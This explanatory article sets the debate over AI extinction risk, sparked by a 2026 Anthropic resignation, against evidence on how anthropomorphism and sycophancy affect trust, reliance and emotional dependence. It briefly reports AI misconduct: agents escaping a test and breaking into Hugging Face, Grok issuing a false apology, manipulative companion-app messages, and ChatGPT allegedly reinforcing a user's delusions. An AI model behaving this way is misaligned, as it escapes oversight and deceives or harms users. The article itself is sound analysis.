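# AI extinction risk and the near-term harms of anthropomorphism and misplaced trust

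## The two concerns and how they came to be set against each other

Public argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) now centers on two concerns. One is that future AI systems could escape human control and kill everyone. The other is that people already treat chatbots as if they had minds, and place too much trust in them and the companies behind them. A person can hold both concerns, but in September 2026 a resignation at the AI company Anthropic set them against each other in a loud public quarrel, and many commentators have treated them as competing since.

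### The quarrel of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent about three years, mostly at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from vast amounts of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence, which nobody has built, means AI more capable than the smartest people. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

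The posts drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, before any of his shares vested, so, as he pointed out, he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what the pressure to race would do later.

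Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him within a day. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend and keep doing so as they become more capable. He wrote that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade", in a post that CBS News reproduced in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks, also writing in a personal capacity, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, as LBC reported in *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was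 "not unreasonable".

Hubinger's number is his own estimate, not Anthropic's, and both he and Coxon were talking about systems that do not exist yet. Hubinger said afterwards that the risk from the models now available is low, as the Financial Express noted in *'AI could kill all humans'*. Coxon told CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction," as quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He said present models might hack into something and damage infrastructure, but he does not think they are intelligent enough to outsmart humanity.

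The replies came quickly, and their complaints differed. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), the columnist Michael Hiltzik argued that the people who run AI systems still controlled them but had stopped paying attention. "It's the humans, not the machines, you should be worried about," he wrote. He quoted Michael Vermeer of the Rand Corporation, a research institute, who thinks that predictions of extinction are treated as forecasts but are closer to prophecies, because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold.

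The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepted that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said, but objected that nobody had asked Hubinger where the number came from. (The post shows how worried a well-placed person is, but doesn't explain how the number was derived.) Ball wanted urgent legislation too, but against fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright infringement and political deepfakes.

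Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI industry, took an intermediate position in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He treated Coxon as a good witness to what people inside the two companies believe and defended him against personal attacks. But he saw less reason to think that such people understand how the world works outside their technical field. He wrote that even if a superintelligent machine had a motive to take over, someone would still have to explain how that would lead to the death of every human being, and that he had never seen anyone do so carefully.

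### What the terms mean

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* uses the phrase for threats to humanity as a species rather than to individuals, and opens with a useful example. Before the first atomic bomb test, Enrico Fermi, one of the physicists who built the bomb, offered his colleagues a bet on whether the blast would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the entire world. Either outcome would have been a catastrophe, but only the destruction of the world would have been an existential one.

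*Near-term harm* is harm that present AI systems already cause, or could cause without further technical advances. For example, people have used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to generate sexualised images of women and underage girls without consent. This became worldwide news in January 2026.

*Anthropomorphism* is the attribution of human traits to something that is not human. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) lists intent, emotion and desire among those traits, and notes that the idea began as a theological accusation against people who gave human features to a god. A recent example comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins, who published two essays in May 2026 about his long exchanges with Claude. James Gleick's *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* (2026) recounts that Dawkins renamed the chatbot Claudia, reported that "she was pleased", and said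 he kept his doubts about her consciousness to himself for fear of hurting her feelings.

*Misplaced trust* is relying on a system more than its reliability, or its maker's interests, would justify. The Grok affair also included an example of this, which James Ball (2026) describes in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*. A user asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology" over the images, and Grok generated one, including an assurance that xAI was reviewing the matter. Reuters apparently mistook this text for a company statement, though xAI had issued no such statement, and other large news outlets then reported that xAI was acting on the problem.

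Those journalists showed both anthropomorphism and misplaced trust when they read a generated text as if a spokesman had written it and relied on it. Either can also occur without the other. A driver who follows a satnav into a river has trusted it too much without supposing that it has feelings, and many people name their cars but still check the oil because they don't assume the car is in good order.

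*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, such as when a chatbot praises a hopeless business plan because the user is clearly proud of it. Companies have a commercial reason to tolerate it. James Ball notes that, in practice, many users prefer friendly systems even to accurate ones.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human input. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) says such tools have changed the way many software engineers work. A programmer who would ask a chatbot for a few lines of code can give an agent a whole bug to fix and come back later.

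*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intended. A small-scale example would be a customer-service program that is rewarded for closing complaints and closes them unread. Researchers also apply the word to the OpenAI agents that got out of a closed test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

### When, how bad, and where it starts

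People usually call the dispute "near-term against existential", but "near-term" describes when a harm arrives and "existential" describes how severe it is. The phrase also tends to imply that existential dangers start in the machine and near-term ones in the people around it. Knowing a harm's timing, severity or origin does not settle the other two.

The use of AI in war is the clearest case that does not fit the division between near-term harm and existential risk. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* revisits 2024 reporting by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who wrote that the Israel Defense Forces were using an AI tool, Lavender, to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. By Abraham's account, the army attacked these people at home, usually at night with their families present, and used another automated system to track when they had gone in. If his account is accurate,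 a present-day AI system was involved in killing on a large scale while under its operators' control and doing what they wanted. "Near-term harm" describes the timing correctly but greatly understates the severity, and "existential risk" does not apply because the human species was never in danger.

Extinction risk can also be a near-term concern that starts with the user. In *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*, the New York Times reporters Broad and Metz (2026) set out the routes to disaster that worried researchers describe, and the one they place soonest doesn't require an AI to rebel. Unskilled but malicious people could use AI to make viruses or toxins that cause disease and death over a wide area. A bad enough pathogen would be an existential risk. In the week the article appeared, Anthropic said it had stopped several efforts by scientists whose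 research could lead to biological weapons.

Timing no longer clearly separates the two concerns. In 2023 critics could describe AI extinction as a distant risk. Coxon, however, told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He may well be wrong, but anyone who believes him is worried about the near term. Meanwhile, some of the harms of anthropomorphism and misplaced trust develop slowly. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026), a paper on the damage done by the chatbot format, counts the loss of skills through overreliance among its effects, and that loss is gradual.

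Most cases of harm have more than one starting point. With the Grok images, users typed the requests, the model produced the pictures, and the company had released a product whose safeguards let them through. A prosecutor, an engineer and a regulator could each correctly trace the harm to a different one of these. The extinction side doesn't blame only the machine either. Coxon's posts are mainly about companies. He says that OpenAI's staff have not understood the stakes and that Anthropic's staff have understood them and are racing anyway.

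Some writers reject the pairing outright. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (the title refers to the habit of stating one's probability of doom), two self-described sceptics of technological apocalypse doubt that AI is close to acting on motives of its own. They still expect it to be dangerous, because governments and criminals can misuse it and software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage".

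### From ELIZA to the 2023 statement

The worry about anthropomorphism is the older of the two. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, the first chatbot. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. The program did little more than match keywords from a small dictionary and rearrange whatever the user typed according to a set of rules. In an exchange that Gleick reprints, a user mentions his wife, and the program prints a request to hear more about his family. He answers that he has no children, and the program prints his statement back to him.

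ELIZA worked far better than Weizenbaum expected. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could use it in private. He later wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", and he warned against the "reckless anthropomorphization of the computer". Computer scientists still call the phenomenon the ELIZA effect. The secretary knew how the program operated, which suggests that telling people how a chatbot works may not be enough to prevent the effect.

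Another early warning was about researchers fooling themselves. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that colleagues gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and so assumed what they needed to show. He suggested that they rename the code "G0034" and see whether they could still persuade anyone that it understood something. Emily Bender and Nanna Inie quote him in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026) to support the same complaint about the industry's vocabulary today.

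The extinction argument reached a wide public later. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball points to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and to Stephen Hawking's warnings. Broad and Metz add the effective altruism movement at Oxford, where many of these fears took shape before AI systems could do much. They quote Zack Korman, the founder of an AI security company, who was there at the time and thinks too many people now fit every event to a story they have told for over a decade. Korman takes the early date as a sign that the belief did not wait for evidence, though a believer would answer that the warning came first and the troubling incidents followed.

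On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement signed by some of the best-known people in the field. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", such as pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability or date for extinction and did not explain how it would happen.

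One detailed reply that summer was *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in the magazine *Noema*. Three of the four worked at universities in Montreal and the other was a vice president at Google, so the dispute did not simply divide the industry from its critics. They did not call extinction by AI impossible, but they argued that AI did not fit any of the three ways one species has driven another extinct in the past: competing for the same resources, hunting or over-consuming the other, or altering the climate or the habitat. People supply AI systems with power, chips and raw materials, they argued, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive, at least until machines ran everything from mines to data centres without help. AI could kill on a vast scale if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but somebody would first have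 to build such weapons and hand them over.

Richards and colleagues called each of these steps a checkpoint, a point at which people could see the danger growing and intervene. Since the checkpoints lay far off, they concluded that extinction did not belong beside pandemics and nuclear war, and that making it a global priority would draw attention and money away from harms already under way. They compared the contrary view to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. If the imagined loss is infinite, any probability above zero outweighs every other concern, and they thought this was a poor way to set priorities. But they did not want research on extinction to stop.

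Discussion of extinction risk later faded for a while. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy recalls in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* that people began using AI for work, school and planning children's parties, and stopped talking about the end of the world. When the discussion resumed, current employees of AI companies were putting a number and a date on the risk. AI systems had also changed. In 2023 the public knew AI mainly as a chatbot that answered questions. By the summer of 2026, people were using agents daily, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged hacks carried out by their own AI tools.

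One premise of the *Noema* essay, that people will recognise a checkpoint when they reach it, has come into particular doubt. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that as AI surpasses humans in more respects it is "becoming increasingly difficult to understand exactly how capable it is". His remark does not address the essay's other main premise, that AI depends on people for its power and hardware.

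The older worry has also grown. ELIZA was a laboratory program, but its successors include Replika and Character.AI, commercial services that charge a monthly fee for chatbots presented as friends or lovers. According to Gleick, millions of people spend hours with such systems.

### What each side holds now

People who fear extinction worry that AI will become too dangerous before researchers learn to control it. Coxon told NPR that AI systems are improving very fast, that nobody yet knows how to control them safely, and that nobody knows whether researchers will solve that problem in time if the race continues. Pachocki adds that an AI could become very dangerous by surpassing people at enough things, even if it doesn't match them at everything. The companies keep going because each expects a rival to be more reckless, so Coxon and others are asking for agreements to slow down, both between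 companies and between governments. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support such an effort. People who hold this view accept that the present harms are real, but think society can survive and correct them, which it could not do after extinction.

Their critics focus first on the people who use AI. Bender and Inie object to calling an AI system a friend or a tutor, and even to saying that it makes "mistakes", because such words hide how differently it works from a human mind. They argue that this language oversells the product, so people rely on it too much, and presents the software as the one that acts, which hides the role of the people who built and sold it. Hannah Yee-Fen Lim, in *The dangerous illusion that AI understands, thinks and cares* (2026), regards deception as the main ethical concern and warns that treating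 these systems as humanlike puts the lives of vulnerable people at risk. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) applies the point to hospitals and armies, where exaggerated claims have encouraged the use of AI and people new to the technology are more likely to accept its output even when it is wrong.

These critics see talk of a machine that might decide to kill everyone as another case of the same error, because it credits software with a will. Much of their argument also rests on a testable causal claim that people trust a system more when it has a human-like manner.

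## How human-like behaviour in chatbots affects trust

The claim that a human-like manner makes people trust a chatbot too much assumes a series of steps. The chatbot's output contains human-like cues, such as an apology or a cheerful greeting. The user takes these as signs of a mind, trusts that mind, and relies on its answers. As a result, she accepts something false or tells the chatbot's company something she would otherwise have kept private. Any of these steps could fail even if the others hold. There is good evidence that people see minds in chatbots very readily, but much weaker evidence that this makes them rely on chatbots more.

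### Why people see minds in chatbots

Human-like cues appear even in routine exchanges. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) read 2,000 ChatGPT responses from a public archive of conversations, along with answers to 100 prompts designed to draw out human-like language. They identified 17 kinds of human-like behaviour, including empathy, moral reasoning, apologies and claims to a personal style. Many examples are ordinary enough to miss, such as "I apologize for the confusion" or "Glad you enjoyed it!" Karami and colleagues admit that they interpreted the responses generously. They even counted the common disclaimer opening "As an AI language model" as self-reference. They also chose half of the archived responses because these contained words such as "I" and "you", and the models (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o) are now old. The catalogue therefore shows what the cues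 look like, but not how often today's chatbots produce them.

People may respond to such cues because humans evolved to detect other agents too often rather than too rarely, since failing to notice a lion in the grass is far more dangerous than mistaking the wind for one. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to chatbots, which are built on large language models (LLMs). It describes an experiment in which people walked through an empty virtual forest looking for other beings, after being told that the chance of meeting one was either 5% or 95%. People reported more beings when the forest was misty, but what they had been told to expect affected their reports even more.

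Reinecke and colleagues think something similar happened to Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. In one question to the model, he said he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient. He had, in effect, set his own expectation of finding a mind, like someone told that the forest was full. This is only an analogy, since the people in the forest weren't talking to a chatbot, but it suggests that public talk of AI minds could make people quicker to see one.

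Language is an especially strong cue. In another experiment that Reinecke and colleagues describe, infants of about a year old watched an adult chat with a box covered in brown fur, which beeped back at her in turn. When the box rotated to one side, the infants looked in the same direction, as they would with a person but not with an ordinary object. If taking turns to beep is enough to make a furry box seem like somebody, a chatbot that discusses personal matters in fluent English should seem so much more easily.

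People may keep seeing a mind in a chatbot even when they believe it has none, just as they keep seeing a face in a cloud after reminding themselves that it's a cloud. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for this effect in text. *The Embodied Hijack*, a paper on how evolved minds respond to AI, cites a systematic review which found that people attribute beliefs and goals to systems while acknowledging that the systems have none. Weizenbaum's secretary fits this description. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* suggests that a significant number of other users mean it literally when they say a chatbot has mental states, and leaves open whether they are right. That question matters less for trust than one might expect, because a conscious chatbot could still get facts wrong.

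Even a short video can lead people to attribute more mental capacities to language models. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far such models possess each of 40 mental capacities, from remembering things to feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference was modest, but it appeared again in a new sample nine months later, and it remained when the researchers excluded the capacities the video had mentioned.

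The same participants also rated their trust in what language models produce. Trust was highest among people who had watched the tool video (4.77) and lowest among those who had watched the companion video (4.31). This goes against the idea that seeing more of a mind in a model leads to more trust, because the companion video made people see more of a mind but did not make them more trusting.

### How to measure overreliance

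Trust is an attitude that a person can report without acting on it, while reliance is how she uses a system's answers. To tell whether she relies on the system too much, researchers need to know which answers were wrong and count how many of those she accepted.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 78 of the right answers and 17 of the 20 wrong ones. Her overreliance, the share of wrong answers she accepts, is 17/20, or 85%. Her underreliance, the share of right answers she rejects, is 2/80, or 2.5%.

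This user might think she is doing well. If she corrects the three errors she catches, she finishes with 81 right answers, only one more than the 80 she would have had by accepting everything without reading it. Her score is high because the assistant is usually right, so she won't discover the problem until one of the 17 remaining errors matters.

Neither the overreliance rate nor the underreliance rate means much without the other. A user who accepts every answer has 100% overreliance and no underreliance, and one who rejects every answer has the reverse. If a friendly tone made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, it would raise overreliance but still improve most users' scores when the assistant is right 80% of the time. Reinecke and colleagues mention cases where students would have earned better marks by trusting a chatbot more. The critics' complaint is therefore strongest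 where a chatbot is often wrong, or where one wrong answer can do serious damage.

### Warmth, competence and trust

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on how people respond to a chatbot's manner. The 115 participants each had 18 short exchanges with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth (how friendly it was) and competence (how capable and coherent it was) to a minimal, medium or maximal level, in all nine combinations. Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two exchanges.

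Moving from minimal to maximal warmth raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.3 points, while competence had no significant effect on them. Warmth also raised trust, as the critics say, but only by 0.6 points, about a quarter of the 2.3-point increase from competence.

Nearly all of the increase in trust from warmth came between the minimal and medium settings, and participants did not trust a very warm chatbot significantly more than a moderately warm one. Coldness may reduce trust more than charm increases it. Warmth may also increase trust partly by making the chatbot seem more competent, since participants rated the warmest version 0.4 points more competent than the coldest.

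The other 57 participants talked to a chatbot that varied in empathy. When its replies showed an understanding of the user's point of view, trust rose by about half a point. When the chatbot appeared to share the user's feelings, people found it more human-like and felt closer to it, but did not trust it more. Across the whole study, people who discussed relationships or their lifestyle rated the chatbot as more human-like than people who discussed biology or American history, but trust did not differ between them.

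These results come from a narrow group with an average age under 21, many of them from a university's pool of student volunteers. The study measured trust with a single question, "To what extent do you trust this AI?", so the ratings don't show whether anyone would have acted on a bad answer. Trusting a more competent chatbot is sensible, so a rise in trust doesn't necessarily mean a rise in misplaced trust. Google funded the work and employs three of its authors.

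The words people use to describe a system might affect trust even if the system's manner matters less than expected. Bender and Inie's complaint about the industry's vocabulary depends on this, and Inie had already helped to test it. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI systems. Some people saw descriptions in human-like terms, and others saw versions with those terms removed. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the systems described in human-like terms. The type of product, in combination with the type of human-like language, seemed to matter more.

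This study did not find the effect that the critics' argument predicts, even though it was much larger than the study by Kadambi and colleagues. The effect may still exist, because participants read about imaginary products instead of using real ones, and a single description is weak exposure compared with years of advertising and news coverage. But the result is evidence against the idea that human-like words reliably raise trust by themselves.

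Some evidence suggests that people trust machines more when they seem human. Reinecke and colleagues point to research in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice, none of which affects how well it drives. They also cite *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024), in which 2,165 people used a simulated chatbot through text alone or text with speech. Reinecke and colleagues report that participants who attributed more human qualities to the chatbot also found it more trustworthy. But people who are impressed by a chatbot may well rate it highly on both, without either opinion causing the other.

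### Whether people act on it

All of the trust results so far are about what people say. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, looked at what people did. They asked 410 American adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could switch to it. (The advice really came from people who had taken the test earlier, which let the researchers control its quality. It was right about 62% of the time, roughly as often as the participants were.)

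Participants also rated how conscious they thought ChatGPT was and how capable they thought it was of 20 mental states, ten related to intelligence, such as memory and planning, and ten related to experience, such as happiness and guilt. Of the participants, 57% allowed at least some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious, though most ratings were low.

People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious did not take its advice more often, which counts against the idea that seeing a mind in a chatbot leads people to rely on it. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10), and the data were about 50 times more probable if there was no relationship than if there was a positive one. The results differed by the kind of mental state. People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more feeling, such as hope or guilt, took it slightly less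 often, if anything.

Colombatto and colleagues asked people how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice in general, and those who saw more consciousness in it reported more trust. The participants' answers alone would have supported the critics, but their choices did not. This is a reason for caution about the findings of Kadambi, Inie, Cohn and their colleagues, who all relied on what people reported.

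Critics could reply that intelligence is a human trait too. Bender and Inie object to words that suggest understanding at least as much as to words that suggest feeling, and the people who saw understanding in ChatGPT were the ones who followed its advice. This version of the argument fits the data better, but the study was correlational, so it can't show that seeing intelligence in ChatGPT caused anyone to take its advice. People who say "ChatGPT knows a lot" may mean that it has a mind, or they may only mean that it is usually right. If they believe only that it is usually right, they have good reason to listen to it.

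Chen and colleagues came closest to testing the whole chain. They showed the same videos to 604 new participants, who then answered eight difficult two-choice questions using responses from a fictitious system called Theta. The researchers made half of these responses wrong. The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to language models, including knowing and reasoning, but it did not change how much they relied on Theta. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video and 75.8% of the time after no video, a difference that chance could easily explain.

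Reliance was high in every group. Participants agreed with about 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, which is 80% overreliance and 29% underreliance on the definitions above. These figures need careful interpretation, because a person who ignored Theta and tossed a coin would still have agreed with half of its wrong answers. The researchers also suspect that some participants already held the false belief that Theta's response confirmed. Even so, participants clearly did not distinguish the true answers from the false ones.

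Participants were better at noticing when an answer contradicted itself. Theta said in one response, for instance, that divers could visit a sunken city, then added that diving there was banned. Agreement was 85% for consistent responses and 62% for contradictory ones, and it fell to 57% for contradictory ones among people who had watched the machine video. This offers some support to critics who want companies to describe chatbots as machines, but the main analysis did not examine whether the video also protected people from wrong answers that were internally consistent, which are harder to catch.

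Overreliance doesn't seem to require a human-like manner. Freire and colleagues report three experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant while solving puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. When the assistant's advice was faulty, people did worse than those who had no assistant. Consulting it also made them more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the system's answer with little scrutiny in place of their own judgment. They did not test whether human-like cues contribute to it. If fluent and confident text is enough to cause it, removing all friendliness from a chatbot could leave most of the overreliance in place.

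These experiments were short and the stakes were low. The researchers asked about matters such as populations and sunken cities, and they did not follow anyone over months of talking to the same chatbot. Colombatto and colleagues note that believing a chatbot can feel emotions may matter more when people seek advice about relationships or mental health. The simple story could still be true in those cases, but these experiments don't test it.

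### Harms that need trust and harms that need attachment

Critics say anthropomorphism can cause harms other than leading users to believe false answers. Freire and colleagues list 21 concerns and sort them into five groups by where the harm mainly falls. They don't sort the concerns by whether the harm requires the user to trust the chatbot, but that is not hard to work out for typical cases.

| Group in Freire and colleagues | A typical harm | What the harm depends on |
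|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (what people believe) | Accepting a fluent answer that is false | Trust in the system's accuracy |
| Affective (what people feel) | Feeling guilty about neglecting a chatbot's supposed needs | Attachment |
| Human agency (control and skills) | Losing a skill after handing over the practice of it | Reliance, with or without attachment |
| Normative (blame and moral status) | Blaming "the AI" for an accident and letting its makers off | Seeing the system as a responsible agent |
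| Societal and institutional | Managers treating an output as an independent expert's opinion | Trust in the system's competence |

The weak link between seeing a mind in a chatbot and relying on its answers counts strongly against the epistemic concerns, at least insofar as they blame a human-like manner. It counts much less against the affective concerns, because a person can doubt every fact a companion chatbot produces and still find it hard to stop talking to it. Freire and colleagues describe Replika users who felt obliged to look after the chatbot's emotional needs, sometimes ahead of their own. They also cite research on companion apps that generate manipulative messages when a user tries to say goodbye. Such messages can work even on someone who wouldn't rely on the chatbot for facts.

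Colombatto and colleagues found tentative evidence that attachment to chatbots doesn't always go with trust in what they say. The more often people used companion apps such as Replika, the more consciousness they attributed to ChatGPT and the less often they took its advice. The study can't establish why. These users may have seen enough chatbot errors to be wary, or different kinds of people may choose such apps.

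Sycophancy is harder to classify because it can work through either route. Praise for a bad business plan might persuade the user that the plan is sound, or it might just make the chatbot more pleasant company than a friend who would point out the flaws.

Disclosing private information, the other outcome in the critics' chain, also involves trust, but of a different kind. Someone who tells a chatbot about an affair has to feel that it is discreet or on her side, but she need not think it is accurate. Freire and colleagues point out that users who feel they are confiding in a sympathetic listener may be giving information to the company that runs the system. Users may also wrongly assume that the company monitors their conversations to keep them safe.

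This part of the case rests mostly on argument so far. The trust experiments described here measured whether people believed a chatbot or said they trusted it, but none measured what they were willing to tell it. Kadambi and colleagues did ask how close people felt to the chatbot, which seems more relevant. Warmth raised closeness by about 0.8 points and competence by about 0.4, whereas competence had the larger effect on trust. If closeness leads people to confide, a friendly manner could affect what they disclose much more than what they believe.

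## What harm human-like chatbots have done to users

Users, bereaved families and nine US states have sued chatbot companies over serious harm, most of it of four kinds. Users may become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, or have delusions that its replies reinforce. If they are suicidal, its replies may fail to guide them towards help, or may make things worse. They may also follow wrong advice from it about something important.

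Researchers have tested the first of these in randomised trials and found small effects or none. Much of the evidence on the other three comes from lawsuits, where each side's account is only an allegation until a court rules on it.

### Emotional dependence

The largest trial came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they chose. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being without it) and problematic use (compulsive use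 that damages the rest of someone's life).

At average levels of use, people in both voice groups finished slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. These advantages faded with heavier use, especially for the neutral voice. The engaging voice didn't produce the worst results, which counts against the idea that a human-like manner makes people dependent, but the differences were too small to support a firm conclusion.

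The trial also offers some evidence on whether a human-like manner leads people to confide. Participants disclosed more about themselves in text than by voice, perhaps because typing is more private. They disclosed more overall to the engaging voice than to the neutral one, but no more about their feelings.

Across all groups, people reported feeling slightly less lonely after four weeks, but also spending less time with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so either change could have come from something else, such as the holidays or the time of year.

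The results for heavier users are more worrying. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the trial lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their earlier scores. But participants chose how much to use it. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have felt lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for her earlier score would not account for that. People who saw the chatbot as a friend, or trusted it more, were also more dependent on it. The researchers asked about friendship and trust only at the end, so the dependence may have come first.

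In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a score for how satisfied people were with their social lives) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group after one week and after two, but the difference had disappeared by the end.

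Replika did not prove especially habit-forming either. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, compared with 62% of the word-game players. But a trial of this size could easily miss a small effect, or a serious effect on a few people.

Guingrich and Graziano also tested the idea that people who want company see more of a mind in the chatbot, and that this makes their conversations with it affect their lives more. The data fitted this idea. People who wanted company more at the start attributed more human qualities to Replika (a correlation of 0.40), and people who attributed more human qualities to it reported a greater impact on their social lives (0.52). Anthropomorphism accounted for a little over half of the statistical link between wanting company and reporting an impact.

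The "impact" score measured how far each answer was from neutral, so "very helpful" and "very harmful" got the same score, and a high score does not necessarily mean harm. When Guingrich and Graziano separated helpful from harmful effects, people who saw Replika as more human reported more helpful ones. Their social health scores showed no such link, so the benefit may have been partly a matter of perception.

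The mediation result has another weakness. The researchers randomly assigned people to use Replika but could only measure how human they thought it was, so the link between that perception and the outcome could be only a correlation, as in Cohn and colleagues' study of trust. A proper test would randomise how human the chatbot seems, for example by giving half the users a more machine-like version.

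Neither trial provides much evidence about the people critics worry about most. Participants in the ChatGPT trial used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, whereas the lawsuits describe intense relationships that lasted for months. Guingrich and Graziano found no sign that psychologically vulnerable people reported larger effects, but only 31 of their Replika users were in that group.

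Some users value these conversations. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness in the short term, and one suggesting they might help prevent suicide. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week trial in which researchers encouraged 89 people to talk to chatbots about their emotional lives, while 60 others carried on as usual. The first group grew more attached to the chatbots but not more dependent on them, and came to enjoy time with other people more. Some said they found it easier to open up because the chatbot did not judge them.

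### Reinforced delusions

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. If a man said that his mother was spying on him, a friend would probably question it, but a sycophantic chatbot might support the belief at any hour, for as long as he kept typing.

The family of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, alleges that this happened to him. He killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two lawsuits over the deaths, one for each estate. According to his estate, ChatGPT's replies supported his beliefs that people had put computer chips in his brain and that his mother was trying to kill him. The replies also allegedly stated that his love had brought the program to life and given it a soul, which would make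 anthropomorphism part of his delusion.

In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the estate's case. OpenAI had argued that it duplicated the case about Adams, but the judge found the two different enough for both to continue. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

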